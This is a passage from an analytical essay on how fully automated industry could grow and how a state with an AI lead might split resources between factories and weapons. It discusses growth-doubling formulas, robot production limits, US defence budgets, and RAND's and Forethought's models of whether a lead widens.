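Machinery and metals start small, so in the model their output doubles within months. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries to grow, because it is already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital. Since every industry uses energy, Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

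Energy output doubles after 2.4 years if plants run round the clock, consumption stays at today's level, and new plants start work at once. If plants instead keep today's hours, doubling takes 4.3 years. Much of the early speed therefore comes from running existing plants at night, which is a form of economy-wide surge capacity.

Construction delays and a limit on investment lengthen the wait, even with plants running day and night:

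| Most that the economy invests | Construction delay | First doubling | Second doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All it can, with consumption held constant | None | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| All it can, with consumption held constant | Half a year | 4.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 50 percent of output | Half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 30 percent of output | Half a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
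| 30 percent of output | One year | 6.7 years | Over 3.3 years |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. The model may be too optimistic, because it assumes a planner who knows what every industry needs and never builds the wrong plant. But it also starts from today's economy, and the country may already be making far more machinery and robots by the time full automation arrives.

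The early growth in machinery and metals helps a state that wants weapons, since missiles and drones need both. But in the model those goods are used to make more capital, so diverting any metal to missiles slows the growth.

### A formula for the first doubling

A simpler model in the second part of the study shows what the first doubling depends on. An economy makes Y worth of goods a year. Investors put a share f of that into fully automated industry, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. The automated capital K therefore grows by gK + fY a year. If it starts from nothing, after t years it reaches:

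- K = (fY ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

If it takes v dollars of capital to make a dollar of output a year, automated industry makes K ÷ v a year. Total output has doubled once that equals Y, the output of the old economy, which happens after:

- t = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + gv ÷ f) years

The United States puts about 13 percent of its output into physical capital. With f at 0.13, g at 0.6 and v at 3, the first doubling takes 4.5 years. If investors put in only 0.1 percent of output, it takes 12.5 years. Binder reports about five and twelve years for these two cases.

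Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only eight years, because most of the investment comes from the automated industry itself. The growth rate, g, has a larger effect. With f at 0.13 and g at 0.6, the doubling takes 4.5 years. It takes 6.9 years if g is 0.3 and 2.8 years if g is 1.2.

Investing the full 13 percent is unrealistic because it would leave nothing for new homes or for replacing worn-out machines in the old economy. But investing half as much would still double output in 5.6 years.

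A state could also gain a lot of military strength before the doubling. With 13 percent invested, automated industry would make a tenth as much as the old economy after about a year and a half, though construction delays would push that date back, perhaps by a year or more. A tenth of American output is several times what the country spends on new weapons.

### Three stages

Binder's model begins when machines can do everything. In a 2025 study for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect industry to speed up before then, and they divide the process into three stages.

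In the first stage Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them and advise them in real time. They estimate that this could double output per worker, that better management could triple it, and that former office workers moving to manual jobs could double it again. They round the product to a tenfold increase.

A tenfold increase in output seems too high, because it would need roughly ten times the materials and far more machine time, and weapons plants are already short of parts. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also finds a much smaller gap between good and average plants, with a plant at the 90th percentile getting about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than an average one. Binder assumes that AI could close only about a third of the spread between good and bad plants. Doubling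 or tripling output this way is easier to believe, and it would still be very valuable because it doesn't require capable robots.

Fully autonomous robot factories come next. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how fast they could multiply. First, American manufacturing's machines and buildings are worth about twice what it produces in a year, which suggests a doubling time of two years, or about one if the factories also run at night under expert AI control. The second estimate, also about a year, is based on how soon a robot could earn back its cost, with an allowance for the expense of building new factories quickly. By comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

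Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after the number of robots has doubled one to five times. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings and the first three take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. After five and a quarter years there would be 512 times as many robots, compared with 38 times at a constant growth rate.

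The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger things. Military planners can ignore this stage for now. Davidson and Hadshar point out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and suggest that machines might eventually do the same. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such biological comparisons weak evidence on their own, because nobody knows whether they apply to machines.

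### How many robots there are

The supply of robots in 2026 is tiny compared with what these models require. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Most can't do much useful work, so buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. The world also made about 570,000 robotic arms, but at the recent pace annual production takes eight years to double.

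| Humanoid robots per year | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 16,000 | Estimated output |
| 2026 | 30,000 | Forecast of demand |
| With today's supply of precision gears | About 500,000 | Limit if robots got all of them |
| End of 2030, after a surge in demand from late 2027 | 5–10 million | Projection that Denain and Rivière call plausible |

The forecast for 2026 comes from the bank UBS, according to *UBS Identifies When Humanoid Robots Will Invade Factory Floors* (2026). If it is right, the market is doubling about every 13 months, much more slowly than the six months Denain and Rivière found for 2022 to 2025. Outside entertainment and robot training, UBS expects only a small proportion of the robots to do even simple tasks on their own. Tesla plans to start a production line for a million of its Optimus robots at the end of 2026.

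The scarcest part is the reducer, a precision gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about three million planetary reducers, one of the three main types, each year. A typical humanoid needs six, so this supply is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if none go to other products. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, though, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030.

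Making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. A robot that works around the clock all year works as many hours as about four people, so 1.1 million good ones could do the work of the 4.8 million manufacturing jobs that the United States has lost since 1990.

The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, while Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley figure of roughly $200,000 per robot today, falling to $50,000 by 2050. Robots' abilities matter much more than their price, because even a $200,000 robot would pay for itself in about nine months if it could do a person's work day and night.

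An AI lead doesn't guarantee a lead in robots. McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* finds that many of a humanoid robot's important parts resemble electric car parts, which gives China a large share of the capacity to make them. If American AI could run robots well next year, Chinese factories might be best placed to build those robots.

### Can machines do everything yet?

AI and robots can't run an industry today. Binder wrote in August 2026 that AI systems were "not close to AGI" and described failed attempts to automate the writing of studies of this kind. Binder also noted in that essay that AI has produced original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics and writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Robots are less advanced. The best ones can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which is impressive but much easier than building a rocket motor.

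Binder expects AGI to close this gap quickly. An AI that can do every remote job must be good at mechanical engineering and animation, which require spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move. The hardware seems good enough too. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them. A machine that can do skilled work under human control should be able to do the same work under equally good AI control.

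The argument is fairly convincing about hardware. Robots wouldn't need to be fast, since one that works at a quarter of human speed can match a normal worker's yearly output by running around the clock. The argument is less convincing about how soon the AI will be ready. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate physical work later than office work, partly because recordings of physical tasks are scarce and expensive to collect. Arms plants also need very reliable workers, because a robot that damages one missile seeker in 50 could easily cost more than it saves.

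### Objections and replies

Most economists expect growth far slower than annual doubling. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to imagine that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the economists expected GDP to grow by only 3.5 percent a year. They cited slow adoption, ageing populations and infrastructure shortages, among other things, as reasons to expect no big break from past trends in general.

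Cunningham (2025) argues that such forecasts are low because most academic estimates assume AI will get no better. Binder similarly argues that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen. The survey is evidence against both explanations, because the economists answered on the assumption that AI would be very capable. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree more about what such AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive.

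But the survey doesn't refute Binder either, because its scenario has AI surpassing people at most tasks, which is less than full automation. GDP also measures value rather than physical output, so it could grow more slowly than output if machines made goods extremely cheap. Epoch AI notes that measured GDP growth could even fall during full automation. For military purposes, the number of missiles matters more than their contribution to GDP. If machines could do every task cheaply, Binder's calculation seems a better guide than experience with past technologies.

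Another objection is that machines won't be able to do some tasks. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers could move to that one and leave the other 19 to machines, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. This assumes that workers can learn the remaining task, which could take an accountant years if the task is installing chip-making tools. But even if people had to do 30 percent of the work, output could more than triple, which would be enough to matter in a war.

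Some people who otherwise accept the argument worry that chip supply would limit growth, because chip plants are complex and slow to expand, and every automated worker needs computing. Replying to readers on the forum as djbinder, Binder doubts this, because chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs. But Binder also admits to not having studied the question in detail.

How fast such an industry could grow depends mostly on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. If one server can do the work of 130 people, replacing the roughly 160 million workers in the United States would take about 1.2 million servers, or ten million chips, which is a large but feasible order. If replacing each worker takes 100 times as much computing, the country would need a billion chips, and chip plant capacity would limit growth for years.

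Input-output tables can also hide missing industries. The tables group machinery into a few broad categories, so the model can expand each category smoothly from today's output. But a country that imports an essential tool and makes none itself has no production of that tool to expand. Binder's second part assumes that existing imports continue, which a war could prevent.

Governments might also restrict robots, and companies might be slow to use them. Binder thinks rules would delay growth but not stop it, since a country that banned robots would see its neighbours get rich. Businesses might adopt AI workers faster than they adopted earlier machines, because hiring a capable AI is more like hiring a skilled person than learning to use a new tool. Binder calls a few years of delay a "rounding error" when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for a forecast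 of the century, but a three-year delay matters to a state with an AI lead of seven months.

None of this shows how likely explosive growth is. The introductory note to Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, makes this point about the whole study. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) likewise accepts earlier models of explosive growth as thought experiments but finds their methods limited. People who have estimated the probability disagree less than one might expect. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate, one side puts the chance at 65 percent once AI automates the vast majority of tasks. These are personal judgements that cannot be tested against the record of past economies.

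### Why growth could be faster

The estimates might also be too low, because the first two parts of Binder's study assume production methods that companies chose for human workers. The third part drops that assumption but still uses only methods that exist or once existed. It finds that industry could at most double every four to eight months, a continuous growth rate of 1 to 2 a year.

Factories without people don't need offices, drivers' cabs or payroll departments, and Binder is most confident about cutting these. Machines could also be less durable. Companies now buy machines that last 30 years because borrowing is cheap and the machines will still be useful at the end. If the economy doubles every year, it makes more sense to build a cheaper machine sooner and replace it when it breaks.

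Old production methods could also help. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with expensive equipment, and its maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947 as a result. If robots make labour cheap again, a steel mill that uses fifty workers and simple equipment may be a better choice than one that uses five workers and far more machinery. Binder's model can use the best method from five different years, which, combined with the other savings, raises the rate to about 1.7 to 1.8. These gains are less certain because nobody has built an industry this way and some of the old products are hard to compare with modern ones.

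Delays matter more as growth speeds up. If new capital takes L years to start work, and the economy would grow at rate b without that delay, its actual growth rate g satisfies:

- g = b × e^(−gL)

A half-year delay cuts a rate of 0.6 to about 0.47, a loss of a fifth, and a rate of 2 to about 1.13, a loss of more than two-fifths. A state that could already make machines very quickly would therefore gain a lot by building and installing things faster.

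New technology could raise the limit further. Epoch AI describes a later part of Binder's work, in which Binder designs a minimal solar power system that could double in a matter of weeks if robot labour were plentiful. Energy therefore need not always be the slowest part, but the whole economy may not keep up, since robots and chips have much longer supply chains than solar panels.

Growth still starts slowly at these faster rates. If the maximum growth rate is 1.5, the middle of the range in Binder's third part, and 13 percent of output is invested, the formula gives a first doubling after 2.4 years, not counting construction delays. That is about four times as long as the average gap between American and Chinese models.

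## Dividing resources between weapons and factories

Every missile that an automated industry makes slows its growth a little, so a state has to choose between weapons and factories. Weapons made now add strength at once. New factories eventually add more, but none until they are working.

### The simplest case

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose a state's industry can make either weapons or more industry, and can switch completely from one to the other overnight. If it reinvests all its output, its capacity grows at a continuous rate g. The state knows that it will need the weapons in T years and wants as many as possible by then. If capacity starts at one unit a year and the state makes only weapons for the last s years, it ends up with:

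- weapons = s × e^(g(T − s))

The total is highest when s = 1/g. If the state puts one more unit of output into industry with s years to go, the added capacity lets it produce g more units a year, or g × s units of weapons by the date. Using that output directly would have given one unit of weapons, so reinvesting is better as long as g × s is more than one.

At g = 0.6, roughly the rate Binder calculates for a fully automated economy, 1/g is 20 months. A state with four years to prepare should therefore reinvest for the first 28 months and make only weapons for the last 20. The table compares this plan with two others, counting weapons in years of initial output.

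| Plan | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons from the start | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Even split throughout | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Factories for 28 months, then weapons | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 6.8 |

The even split does badly because it makes weapons early, when factories would be a better use of output, and builds factories near the end, when too little time remains for them to produce more than they took to build.

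Building factories first gives the most weapons after four years, but it adds no weapons for the first 28 months and doesn't overtake the weapons-first plan until about month 37. A rival that knows this has a reason to attack early. If war may come within 20 months, the state should make weapons from the start.

### When the date is unknown

Suppose war is equally likely to come after one year or after four. If the state builds factories first, it will have no new weapons after one year and 6.8 units after four, an average of 3.4. If it makes weapons from the start, it will have 1.0 unit after one year and 4.0 after four, an average of 2.5. Building factories first gives the higher average, but few governments would accept an even chance of facing an attack with no new weapons.

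As a compromise, the state could make weapons for one year, build factories for the next 16 months, and then make weapons again. It would have 1.0 unit of weapons after one year, the same as under the weapons-first plan, and 4.7 after four years, which is more than under that plan. Compared with building factories first, the state would have about two fewer units after four years for each unit ready after one.

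This suggests building enough weapons to discourage an early attack before building factories. A state that already has a large stock can start on the factories sooner. A state could also buy weapons abroad while it builds factories. Harrison points out that imports use other countries' factories and workers, but allies may need the same weapons themselves.

### Obsolescence, conversion and delay

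If weapons become obsolete quickly, a state should make them later. Suppose they lose half their value every six months, as in the earlier drone example. The best time to switch from building factories to making weapons is then about 10 months before the war instead of 20. After four years, the stock would be worth 3.3 units of new weapons, compared with 0.7 if the state had made weapons from the start. This assumes the factories can make the newer designs. If they can't, the factories lose value too.

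Building factories first is less attractive if they can't switch to making weapons quickly and fully. If industry produces nothing for six months during the switch, the four-year weapons total falls from 6.8 units to 5.0. If the switch takes a year, the total is 3.7, less than the state would have had by making weapons from the start. Even a quick switch may leave much of the new capacity unusable. In the Second World War, an aircraft-engine rod took almost four times as many operations to make as a Cadillac rod. If all the new industry lost output in that proportion, the state would end up with only about 1.8 units.

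Conversion is even harder when the designs come from newer companies such as SpaceX. Harrison notes that these companies can improve their products quickly because they make most of their own parts, but that other factories can't easily build their designs.

The growth rate matters even more. At g = 0.3 the state should switch to weapons 40 months before the war, and at g = 0.1 ten years before. If a new factory also needs L years before it produces anything, the state should switch L + 1/g years before the war. With L at three years, near the low end for a new arms plant, and g still at 0.6, it should switch four years and eight months before. So a state that builds at today's speed and expects war within four years should generally put its resources into weapons.

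That conclusion assumes that existing factories can use the resources. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $6.1 billion for 1,429 Patriot interceptors, or about $4.3 million each. At that price, the $8 to $9 billion that Lockheed is spending on its plants would buy around 2,000 interceptors. But the existing line makes only about 650 a year and already has years of orders, so ordering more would mostly lengthen the backlog. In this case the state gives up few weapons in the short run by building new plants, unless the plants take engineers or machine tools from the existing line.

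### How much a state can spend

Harrison estimates that a country can spend at most about 35 to 45 percent of its GDP on defence. The United States has exceeded 10 percent in only four wars: 13 percent in the Civil War, 16 percent in the First World War, 43 percent in the Second and 14 percent in Korea. Israel reached 30 percent in 1975.

Harrison calls this a rough ceiling that varies with the country, the length of the war and foreign aid. Because it is based on what countries have spent, it may understate what a desperate state could manage, or overstate what a state could manage without aid. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military spending, estimates that Ukraine's military spending was 40 percent of GDP in 2025. But Ukraine also received $52.2 billion in foreign support for its state budget that year, equal to more than 60 percent of its military spending.

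The first two columns of figures below come from SIPRI. The last shows how many times larger spending would be at 40 percent of GDP.

| Country | Military spending, 2025 | Share of GDP | Possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $954 billion | 3.1% | 13 times |
| China | $336 billion (estimate) | 1.7% | 24 times |
| Russia | $190 billion (estimate) | 7.5% | 5 times |
| Ukraine | $84 billion (estimate) | 40% | None |

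The United States now spends 2.8 times as much on its military as China. If both spent 40 percent of GDP, the ratio would fall to about 1.6. These figures use market exchange rates, which probably understate how much China can buy at home. A long mobilization could therefore favour China more than current budgets suggest.

Both countries are far below the ceiling, and the supply of factories, parts and skilled workers would limit a rapid build-up long before the size of their economies did.

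### Weapons and plant in the American budget

Most military spending doesn't buy weapons. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) shows that procurement took $174 billion of the Pentagon's $862 billion budget in fiscal year 2025. That was 20 percent of the budget and about 0.6 percent of GDP. Procurement's share of the budget rose to 22 percent in 2026 and would reach 28 percent under the 2027 request. Outsiders can't make a similar calculation for Russia because about 79 percent of its national defence budget was classified in 2025, according to SIPRI's estimate.

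The 2027 request totals $1.45 trillion, of which $350 billion would come from a separate one-time package. Forecast International's *Inside the Pentagon’s Historic $1.5 Trillion FY27 Budget Request* (2026) reports that total munitions procurement would rise from $26.8 billion to $76.3 billion. The one-time package puts much more into industry than into munitions:

| Part of the $350 billion package | Requested |
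|---|---|
| Industrial base | $113.1 billion |
| Munitions | $47.0 billion |
| Military AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion |

Only part of the industrial money would build arms plants. Critical minerals account for $48.7 billion of it, including $18 billion for a stockpile. Another $20 billion would support government loans to companies, and much of the rest would go to suppliers of parts such as rocket motors. This split makes sense if inputs are scarcer than assembly lines. The AI money is a third use of resources, besides weapons and factories, because a state with an AI lead must also pay to maintain that lead.

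Congress seems more willing to pay for weapons than for factories. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into the regular budget. The committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $40.6 billion in its bill for multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence programme and $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter. If all of that comes out of the $69 billion, about $13 billion is left for everything else in the request. Most of the money for factories would then depend on Congress passing the rest of the request.

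The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* makes a good argument for funding munitions every year. It says companies invest in new capacity when they expect steady orders, and it calls one-time funding for multiyear contracts "a contradiction in terms". If that is right, buying weapons steadily also gets factories built. The JASSM line was ready for the Iran war because of steady orders.

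Pentagon officials reply that one-time money suits temporary increases and gives them more flexibility over when to commit it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). That argument makes more sense for a factory, which the state builds once, than for missiles, which it has to keep buying. But the committee reports that almost a year after Congress passed a similar package in 2025, the Pentagon had committed only half the money. For a new plant, that delay adds to the construction time.

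### Debt and political will

The United States has borrowed heavily for every major war, so a state that enters a war with large debts may find it harder to pay for new factories and weapons. Harrison cites research suggesting that debt above 90 percent of GDP slows growth. Economists dispute that threshold, partly because slow growth also causes debt. The interest rate lenders demand is probably a better warning sign.

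Russia shows that military spending can strain an economy well below Harrison's ceiling. Reuters' *Russia raises 2027 military spending by 27%, budget documents show* (2026) reports a plan to spend 17.1 trillion roubles on defence in 2027, 27 percent more than originally budgeted. The government has doubled its estimate of the 2026 deficit, to 3.2 percent of GDP. A new tax on metals and mining companies would raise about 200 billion roubles a year, only about 1 percent of planned defence spending, and would leave those companies with less money to invest in supplying arms factories.

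Some limits on debt are political choices. Germany normally limits its budget deficit to 0.35 percent of GDP, but in 2025 it exempted military spending above 1 percent of GDP from that rule. SIPRI reports that German military spending rose by 24 percent that year.

Political will limits US defence spending much more than the size of the economy does. The Heritage Foundation (2026), which campaigns for higher defence spending, estimates that a $1.5 trillion budget would be about 5 percent of GDP. The Senate committee's figures imply about 4.5 percent. Congress may not approve even that much. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, reports that it was unclear in November whether enough Republicans supported the one-time package. A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said it was "not going to happen" at that size,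 according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

Harrison argues that people accept great sacrifices when they think their country's survival is at stake, but may resist even small ones for a less urgent threat. This is a problem for the factories-first plan, which needs the most money years before a war, when the threat is easiest to doubt. But factories bring jobs to the districts where they are built, which may win the plan some votes.

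### Could AI raise the ceiling?

AI-driven growth would raise the amount a state can spend on defence even if the maximum share of output it can spend stayed the same. It could also raise that share. For example, a country might produce 100 units of goods, spend 40 on defence and need the other 60 for civilian use. If AI doubles output and civilian needs stay at 60, the country can spend 140 on defence, or 70 percent of its output.

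Civilian needs would probably grow too, because a larger industry needs more maintenance and people would expect to share in the gains. If civilian needs rose to 90, defence could still take 110, almost three times as much as before. Robots might also make mobilization easier to accept, since fewer people would have to leave their jobs to work in arms plants.

Growth helps with debt as well. If output doubles and the debt doesn't change, the debt halves as a share of GDP. But lenders would probably demand higher interest once they could earn more by investing in automated factories, and governments that now depend on taxing wages would have to tax the owners of machines instead.

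A first doubling that takes four to five years may come too late for a state to use a short AI lead. If lenders expect the growth, the government could borrow against it before then, but it couldn't buy more missiles than existing factories can make until new ones are built.

### Would private AI investment help?

Private companies are already building much of the computing power that a military would need for planning, weapon design and cyber operations. A government could rent or requisition it, at least for unclassified work.

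Most of this investment is poorly suited to making weapons. A one-gigawatt data centre costs roughly four times what Lockheed is spending on its missile plants, but an arms maker can't use its chips to fill shells or cast rocket motors. Only the data centre's power supply and its builders would be of much use.

Private money could also go directly into arms production. The Pentagon's munitions agreements already combine public funding with companies' own investment. The one-time package's $20 billion for loans would help the department use up to $200 billion in lending authority Congress has already approved. If those loans financed arms plants and their suppliers, they would raise weapons output far more than the same investment in data centres.

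Investment in robots and general-purpose machine shops falls between buying weapons and building factories. A shop that makes car parts could switch to missile parts fairly quickly if its machines were accurate enough and the military had already approved its work. Before the Second World War, the United States placed educational orders, which were small contracts that gave manufacturers practice in making military goods. Similar orders would shorten the changeover to weapons production that makes building factories first so risky.

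## How rivals can copy, counter or block the build-up

A state that builds factories before weapons gives its rivals several years to respond. They can copy its AI, find cheap defences against its new weapons, cut off its supplies or attack before the factories are ready. Whether its AI lead becomes lasting strength depends on whether the gap between it and its rivals widens or closes during those years.

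### What a head start is worth

Binder argues that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. The general rule is:

- leader's output ÷ follower's output = ratio of their starting sizes × 2^(head start ÷ doubling time)

If both economies grow at the same rate after that, the ratio stays fixed, so the follower neither catches up nor falls further behind.

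The fourfold figure applies only once automated industry makes up almost the whole economy. The advantage is much smaller at first, according to Binder's formula for the first doubling, with 13 percent of output invested and a growth rate of 0.6. The table shows how many times larger the leader's total output would be than the rival's if both countries started at the same size.

| Years since the leader began | Two-year lead | Seven-month lead |
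|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Eventually | 3.3 | 1.4 |

After four and a half years, when the leader's output has just doubled, a seven-month lead gives it less than 20 percent more output than its rival. The leader's advantage is larger if only automated factories make weapons. At the four-and-a-half-year mark, it would have four times the automated output of a rival two years behind, and about one and a half times that of a rival seven months behind.

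### The Gulf War as a precedent

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects much more from a head start because AI would also invent better weapons. His essay series Situational Awareness uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

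Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could be just as decisive. It might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

Technology clearly mattered a lot in the 1991 Gulf War, but the coalition also had other advantages. Its aircraft had bombed the Iraqi army for more than five weeks before the ground war began, its crews were better trained, and the open desert suited their long-range sights. If two equal forces of 3,000 tanks fought under Lanchester's rules and the winner lost only 31, each of its tanks would have to be nearly 50 times as effective as the enemy's. AI guidance made Ukrainian drones perhaps three times as effective, but comparing the two figures gives technology too much credit for the 1991 result, because the first figure includes the coalition's other advantages.

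The coalition also fought with weapons it had already designed, built and learned to use. An AI lead starts as knowledge, which the leader still has to turn into equipment. Even if AI delivers ten years of military research every year, a rival seven months behind is only about six years behind at the normal pace of research. A rival two or three years behind would face a gap of 20 to 30 years, like Iraq's, so Aschenbrenner's comparison depends on a much longer lead than the United States has had so far.

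Aschenbrenner's more recent example, the interception of about 99 percent of 300 Iranian missiles fired at Israel, is less convincing since the 2026 war. American defences were also far more advanced than Iran's missiles in that war, but it used up about two-thirds of the US Patriot stock.

### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for a state to achieve "complete world domination". *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes a narrower concept. A state has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead until a rival can no longer catch up, which does not necessarily give it military dominance.

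Sytsma models two blocs and the gaps between them in AI quality (x), AI use across the economy (z) and computing hardware (h). Some versions add a gap in ordinary capital. The gaps are logarithms, so a gap of 0.7 means that the leader has twice as much. Once the initial head start is over, they change each year like this:

- change in x = λx × x + β × the gap in AI actually running
- change in z = ρ × x + λz × z − a penalty if hardware is short
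- change in h = μ × the income gap + λh × h

β measures how much AI improves through use, ρ how much better AI increases its use, and μ how strongly extra income increases investment in hardware. A negative λ means that a gap fades by itself as rivals copy and catch up. If λ is −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. A positive λx means that better AI helps its owner build still better AI.

The model has four cases, depending on whether hardware is scarce and how quickly investment responds:

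| | Enough hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | Use improves AI, and better AI increases use | Extra income buys hardware, which allows more use |
| Slow investment | The same loop, but the income gap opens later | Income, hardware and capital build up together slowly |

With enough hardware, the lead can widen without self-improving AI if β × ρ is greater than λx × λz. If both gaps would otherwise halve every five years, λx × λz is about 0.02, so β and ρ need to be only about 0.15 each. Scarce hardware slows the leader, but it doesn't always help the follower, because the richer side can pay to end its shortage sooner.

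Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations covering 20 years, drawing the parameters at random from wide ranges. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. These are the results, averaged over fast and slow investment:

| Head start | Lead fades | Lead grows, but stays under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
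| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

The length of the head start mostly affects how large a growing lead becomes, and has almost no effect on whether the lead fades. Many of these growing leads are modest. In the runs that stayed under 100-fold, the leader's income after 20 years was on average 1.3 times the follower's.

These shares depend on the range chosen for λx, so they should not be read as probabilities. Sytsma draws λx from −0.30 to 0.50, so AI is self-improving in about five-eighths of the runs, and almost all of those diverge whatever the other parameters are. The upper limit of 0.50 is based partly on guesses that half of software progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader.

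Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 included self-improving AI. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without it, in which a technology lead fades by itself, only 82, or about 5 percent, reached that gap. For readers who doubt that AI will be strongly self-improving, the model is therefore evidence that extreme dominance is unlikely within 20 years.

Even with self-improving AI, the gap between the leader and its rival took about ten years on average to reach 100-fold. The leader would not need a gap that large to win a war, but its rival would have several years to react.

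### Early and late intervention

Sytsma also tests policies that the follower adopts once the leader's income is five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research and hardware investment. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of 100-fold gaps that each policy prevented by year 20.

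| Policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, self-improving AI | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Containment, self-improving AI | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Denial, no self-improving AI | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Containment, no self-improving AI | 10% | 15% | 19% |

Where denial failed, it still delayed the 100-fold gap. The strong version delayed it by about 1.3 years with self-improving AI and 6.9 years without it. Acting earlier helps most when AI is self-improving, raising the share of extreme gaps that strong denial prevents from 12 percent to about 25 percent.

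These results may overstate how well late intervention works, since a country with a fifth of its rival's income would have trouble denying it anything. They are also of little use for judging current export controls, which the leader imposes on the follower. The model leaves out war and alliances too.

### Could one country outgrow the world?

Tom Davidson reaches a similar question by a different route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If AI and robots let an economy build its own workers, growth may keep accelerating, and a larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one. Davidson illustrates this with the equation:

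- output after t years = Y ÷ (1 − kYt)

Suppose output grows hyperbolically, reaching Y/(1 − kYt) after t years, where Y is starting output and k sets the speed. If k is 0.05, the leader starts at 2 and the follower starts at 1, the leader is three times as large as the follower after five years and six times as large after eight. If both grew exponentially at the same steady rate, the leader would still be only twice as large.

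Trade weakens this argument. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries, if they traded with one another, would form an economy three times as large and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that the leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest without trading with them. The United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar change would take the United States to about 70 percent.

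No country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips requires Dutch lithography machines, for example, and replacing every foreign supplier at once might cut output to a third. Davidson thinks a leader could accept that loss if growth were fast enough. If output doubled every year, recovery would take about 19 months. That delay may be tolerable if rivals are set back equally. But a leader seven months ahead could lose its whole advantage to a rival that depended less on imports, so replacing suppliers gradually would be safer.

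Davidson considers copying the strongest objection. The leader has to discover each technology, while followers can buy a robot and take it apart, or learn from the answers an AI model gives. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad. An American model might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and each generation of robots would then build the next.

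Davidson tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The government would have to block sales that make its companies rich. An alliance might do this against an authoritarian rival, but a single democracy would find it much harder to exclude friendly countries.

### How quickly rivals copy AI models

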